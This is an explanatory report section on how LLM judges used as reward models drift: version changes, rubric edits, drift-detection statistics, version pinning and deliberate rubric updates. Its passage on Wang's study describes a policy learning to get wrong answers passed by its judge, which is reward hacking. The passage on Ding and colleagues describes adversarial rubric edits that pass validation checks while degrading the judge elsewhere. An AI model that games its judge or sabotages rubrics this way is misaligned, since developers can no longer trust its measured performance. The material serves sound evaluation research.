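Unlike a judge's standard, a word count changes only if someone changes the counting rule, for example to count "blood-red" as two words instead of one. The length reward can also change if a model sets the target length and the developer replaces that model. If the new model estimates 600 words for a request where the old one estimated 400, the clipped linear reward for a 400-word story falls from 1 to 0.67.

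### Replacing the judge model

Replacing a judge can change which responses score highest, as well as the average score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, October 2026) compared old and new versions of three open models as judges of machine-learning research proposals. Both versions of each model scored the same proposals, 300 for Mistral and 220 for the other two. The table gives the change in the average score, in standard deviations, and then the share of the top-scoring 30% that the new version replaced. Scoring the same proposals twice with one version also changes the selection, so the next column shows how much the update added to that. The last column gives the share of pairs that ended up tied.

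| Update | Average score | Selection replaced | Added by the update | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 35 points | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points | 86% |

The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Most of the 59% turnover would have happened without the update, although that figure looks the most alarming. The Gemma update hardly changed the average, but it accounts for nearly all of the turnover in that row.

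A judge like the new Mistral version would give GRPO very little signal to learn from. If each story independently had a 93% chance of getting the usual score, all eight stories in a group would tie 56% of the time. In most of the other groups, only one story would score differently, and its advantage would be +2.65 or −2.65.

The new Mistral version still wrote specific reasons for each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of its scores, and on code reviews the scores didn't collapse. A developer therefore has to test a new judge on the actual task and prompt.

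A shift can also be an improvement. The new Gemma version was stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and more lenient on the strongest third, and it separated sound from flawed proposals much more clearly. But a pass threshold that suited the old version may not suit the new one. These findings concern evaluation, since Zhang and Yang didn't train a policy with any of these judges.

Newer judges aren't reliably more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared successive releases of MiniMax's models on four sets of judgments and found no significant difference in any of nine comparisons. The code around a judge can also affect the results. In the paper's experiment where two judges debated, the program recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a judge's first verdict, and it didn't log how often this happened. Debate seemed to raise accuracy by up to 32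 percentage points, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of that came from unreadable verdicts. If a new judge writes "Yes, because..." where the program accepts only "YES", the program might also record passes as fails.

### Editing the criteria

Developers often reword a rubric and then check that the judge still agrees with people on a standard test set. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) show in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that this check can miss large changes in the judge's decisions outside that test set. A version of the paper appeared at ICLR 2026 as *When Rubrics Backfire*.

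The judge, Qwen3-14B, chose the better of two responses to requests for help or to potentially harmful requests. The researchers changed only the rubric. They looked for edits that preserved the judge's accuracy on a validation set but lowered it on a different set, where the judge would be used. For comparison, they also made edits intended only to raise validation accuracy. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the judge agreed with people.

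| Datasets | Validation set, before and after the harmful edit | Other set, original rubric | Other set, harmful edit | Other set, ordinary edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-Real | 72.8 → 73.2 | 61.9 | 52.4 | 60.4 |
| Ultra-Creative | 72.8 → 72.1 | 59.1 | 54.5 | 58.2 |
| SafeRLHF-RMB | 68.6 → 70.6 | 82.6 | 54.7 | 85.0 |
| Anthropic-SafeRLHF | 67.4 → 69.1 | 69.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 |

The largest drop in accuracy, 27.9 points, shows how much harm deliberate edits can do. Ordinary edits changed accuracy on the other set by between −4.7 and +2.4 points, a better guide to accidental drift. Proofreading probably wouldn't catch the harmful edits, because people and language models tended to prefer the edited rubrics in blind comparisons.

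The drift also affected models trained on the judge's choices. Ding and colleagues trained them with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. On the kind of request where the edits had made the judge less accurate, another model chose responses from models trained with the edited rubric over those from models trained with the original in only 40% to 42% of comparisons. One edited rubric favored short responses, and the model trained with it began to give one-token answers even when the user needed a brief explanation. These were general chatbot requests, but adding "concise" to a criterion for ghost stories could cause a similar problem.

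Checking edits on a second validation set reduced the loss on Ultra-Real from 9.5 to 4.3 points, but the 27.9-point loss remained. The validation texts therefore need to resemble the texts the judge will score. For a policy in training, those are its current stories.

### When only the texts change

Training exploits a fixed judge's errors, so the judge's error rates can change even if its model and instructions don't. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this with GRPO on grade-school mathematics. Each judge saw the problem and solution, but not the correct answer, and was asked whether the solution's answer was correct. The reward was based on the probability the judge gave to "Yes". To measure drift, Wang set each judge's pass line before training at the level where it passed 80% of correct answers, then kept that line fixed.

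When a 3-billion-parameter judge graded a half-billion-parameter policy, the share of wrong answers it passed rose from 27% to 86%. A 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family passed fewer wrong answers, but its rate still rose from 16% to 47%. Under the smaller judge, the policy's accuracy on test problems fell from 33% to 25%, while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%. The larger judge also accepted a wrong answer from a bigger policy in which every step was right except the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31.

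The texts can also change because users start asking for different things. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues studied this in *PromptOps* (November 2026), using conversations from online shops that people had scored from 1 to 5. Each test used a stream of 500 conversation turns, and the mix of human scores changed abruptly after turn 214. The judge model stayed the same, but a program revised the judge's instructions up to six times using the human scores so far.

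The table shows the judge's average error, in points, for two ways of revising the instructions. In these streams, the low human scores came first, and the judge was GPT-5.4-nano. The percentages compare each error with the same judge's error under its original instructions.

| Revision method | Before the shift | Just after | After the next revision | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the rubric | 0.37 (58% lower) | 0.66 (12% higher) | 0.69 (11% lower) | 0.52 (25% lower) |
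| Rewrite the instructions, then choose examples | 0.41 (51% lower) | 0.49 (21% lower) | 0.51 (26% lower) | 0.51 (27% lower) |

Rewriting the rubric worked very well until the standard shifted, then made the judge worse than it would have been with the original rubric. Kleinkop and colleagues suggest that the rubric had become too specialized to the earlier cases, but they didn't test this. A developer who tunes a judge on stories from early in training takes the same risk. Revising the rubric whenever recent errors grew too large, instead of on a schedule, lowered the average error over the whole stream from 0.53 to 0.47. However, the program received a human score immediately after every turn, which few developers could arrange, and the study covers only evaluation.

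When a developer moves to a stronger policy, the texts the judge scores change all at once. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on older models' answers to mathematics problems, and every judge was less accurate on newer models' answers. Retraining on newer models' answers improved accuracy on such answers by up to 7.6 points and lowered it only slightly on older ones.

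### Finding out whether the judge or the writing changed

If the average score falls, the writing may have become worse or the judge may have become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, June 2026) proposes a way to tell the difference, using a set of texts that people have already scored. The current judge rescores one of these texts at regular intervals. The texts and their human scores never change, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes, the judge or its instructions must have changed.

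With both scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the program calculates

$$g = \frac{\text{judge's score} - \text{human score} + 1}{2}$$

for each rescored text. Let *b* be the average of *g* before monitoring began. To detect a stricter judge, the program keeps a running total that starts at 1, and after each rescored text multiplies it by

$$1 + \lambda(b - g)$$

where λ sets how strongly each result counts and depends only on earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, this factor averages 1, and the chance that the total ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The program can therefore check the total after every text without accumulating false alarms. Li tracked five qualities in two directions, stricter and more lenient, so the alarm threshold was 10/α, or 100 with α = 0.1. Suppose *b* is 0.5, λ is 1, and a new judge scores every text 0.2 lower than the old one did. Each factor is then 1.1, and the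 alarm goes off after 49 rescored texts.

A separate alarm goes off if the judge's scores for new outputs fall. The program combines the two as follows:

- If neither alarm goes off, it reports no change.
- If only the alarm for new outputs goes off, it reports that the system has changed.
- If the alarm for the fixed texts goes off first, alone, or within a set waiting period after the other one, it reports that the judge has changed.

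The waiting period is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of new outputs, and the alarm on those scores may go off first. If the system and the judge have both changed, the program reports only the change in the judge, so the developer still has to check the system afterwards.

Li tested the method on simulated streams of chatbot responses and summaries, using actual judge scores. Partway through, the judge switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 fixed texts and one rescored for every five outputs, the method identified the judge as the cause of the score change in 60 of 60 runs on responses and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 texts and one rescored for every 20 outputs, it caught only 4 of 60 changes on each dataset.

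A stricter judge prompt was the harder test, because a more lenient judge can't trigger an alarm for falling scores. With a waiting period of 300 outputs, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on responses and in all 120 on summaries. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary statistical test on the most recent scores, raised false alarms in 75% of the unchanged response streams.

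Li designed the method for monitoring products. In training, the policy takes the place of the monitored system, and a developer would want to investigate rising scores as well as falling ones. Fixed texts also can't reveal drift that comes from the policy's own writing. If more and more of the policy's ghost stories end on a repeated phrase that the judge wrongly scores highly, the judge's scores for the fixed stories stay the same.

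Detecting that kind of drift requires new human labels on outputs from each saved version of the policy. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends using these labels to test whether a judge's earlier calibration still holds on average for each new policy.

### Fixed versions, reference texts and changeovers

The simplest protection is to keep using the same version of the judge model. A general model name may not guarantee this. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that the company pointed the name "chat-latest" to a new version on June 24, 2026, so any program using that name for its judge got a different judge with no change to its own code. A dated version avoids this, but only until the provider retires it. On June 11, 2026, OpenAI announced it would shut down its August 2025 version of GPT-5 on December 11. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, generally available models normally get at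 least six months' notice, while preview models may get only two weeks. A developer who downloads an open model can keep it indefinitely. The judge's instructions, its sampling settings and the code that reads its verdicts should stay fixed too.

The developer can detect a change in any of these by scoring a fixed set of reference texts. For the ghost stories, the set might contain 200 stories from different stages of training, with readers' verdicts on each criterion and plenty of cases near the pass line. The developer should first score the set several times with the original judge to learn how much its verdicts vary when nothing has changed.

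When the judge has to be replaced, the old and new judges should both score the same current stories. Comparing only their pass totals can hide how often they disagree. Suppose the old judge passes 100 of 200 stories and the new one passes 110. If 25 stories changed from fail to pass and 15 from pass to fail, 40 verdicts changed even though the total rose by only 10.

Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 judge calls, with a different response to each kind of change:

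| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Most texts get the same score, or good and bad texts are hard to tell apart | Don't use the new judge |
| The ranking changes more than repeated scoring would explain | Rescore the old texts, or keep the old judge |
| Only the level of the scores changes | Recalibrate, for example by moving the pass line |

They chose the exact thresholds after seeing some of their data, then applied them to a switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The new version was stricter, and the test indicated that recalibration was needed. On a larger set of proposals, the two versions disagreed on 33% of them at a fixed cutoff, and recalibration reduced this to 19%. Since 19% is still a lot of changed verdicts, a developer who can finish a training run with the old judge probably should.

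### Changing the criteria on purpose

Some developers want the standard to change as the policy improves, because more and more criteria give all its texts the same result. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, the survey of rubrics, describes this as inevitable when the rubric is fixed. *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes the opposite problem early in training, when criteria can be so strict that every text gets a low score.

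In October 2026, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, updated the criteria while training a 4-billion-parameter model to write video scripts:

1. The policy writes eight scripts for a request, and the judge scores them.
2. The program finds the criteria on which all eight scripts got full marks.
3. GPT-5.4 replaces up to three of these with criteria about differences that the rest of the rubric misses. All the other criteria stay the same.
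4. The judge scores the same eight scripts on the new criteria, and GRPO then computes the advantages.

In one example, eight scripts involving a ghost all contained everything the user asked for. The new criterion was whether the story explained its earlier clues. One script turned the ghost into a fear of failure but left the supernatural events unexplained, so it got zero.

Tian and colleagues evaluated the trained models on twelve measures that stayed fixed. The untrained model scored 63.7 out of 100, and training with a fixed rubric for each request raised this to 72.0. Updating the rubric to target flaws in the current scripts raised the score to 75.8, while updating it to reward desirable qualities raised it to 74.0. GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and scored the final scripts, which may have favored the method. However, when five computer science students compared 60 pairs of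 scripts, the majority preferred the one from the updated rubric in 38 pairs and the one from the fixed rubric in 13. On WritingBench, the difference between the two was much smaller (8.34 against 8.26 out of 10).

Updating criteria doesn't always help. Tian and colleagues also adapted two earlier methods, including one from *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports. These versions scored 71.6 and 70.4, slightly below training with fixed rubrics. But *EvoRubric* (2026), which also changes rubrics during training, gained 2 to 3 points over the strongest alternatives on medical, writing and scientific tests.

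With a deliberate update, unlike accidental drift, the developer knows when the standard changed, and the judge applies the same new criteria to every story in a group. But rewards from before and after the update aren't comparable. Suppose a rubric has four equally weighted criteria, and the program replaces one that every story passes with one that half of them pass. The average reward falls by 0.125, even though the stories haven't changed.

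Replacing a criterion also removes the reward for meeting it. If the program drops the criterion for a first-person narrator once every ghost story has one, later stories could switch to the third person without losing any reward. Tian and colleagues found, however, that later scripts still mostly met the earlier requirements. A developer can check for such lapses by having the judge keep scoring the dropped criteria without counting them in the reward.
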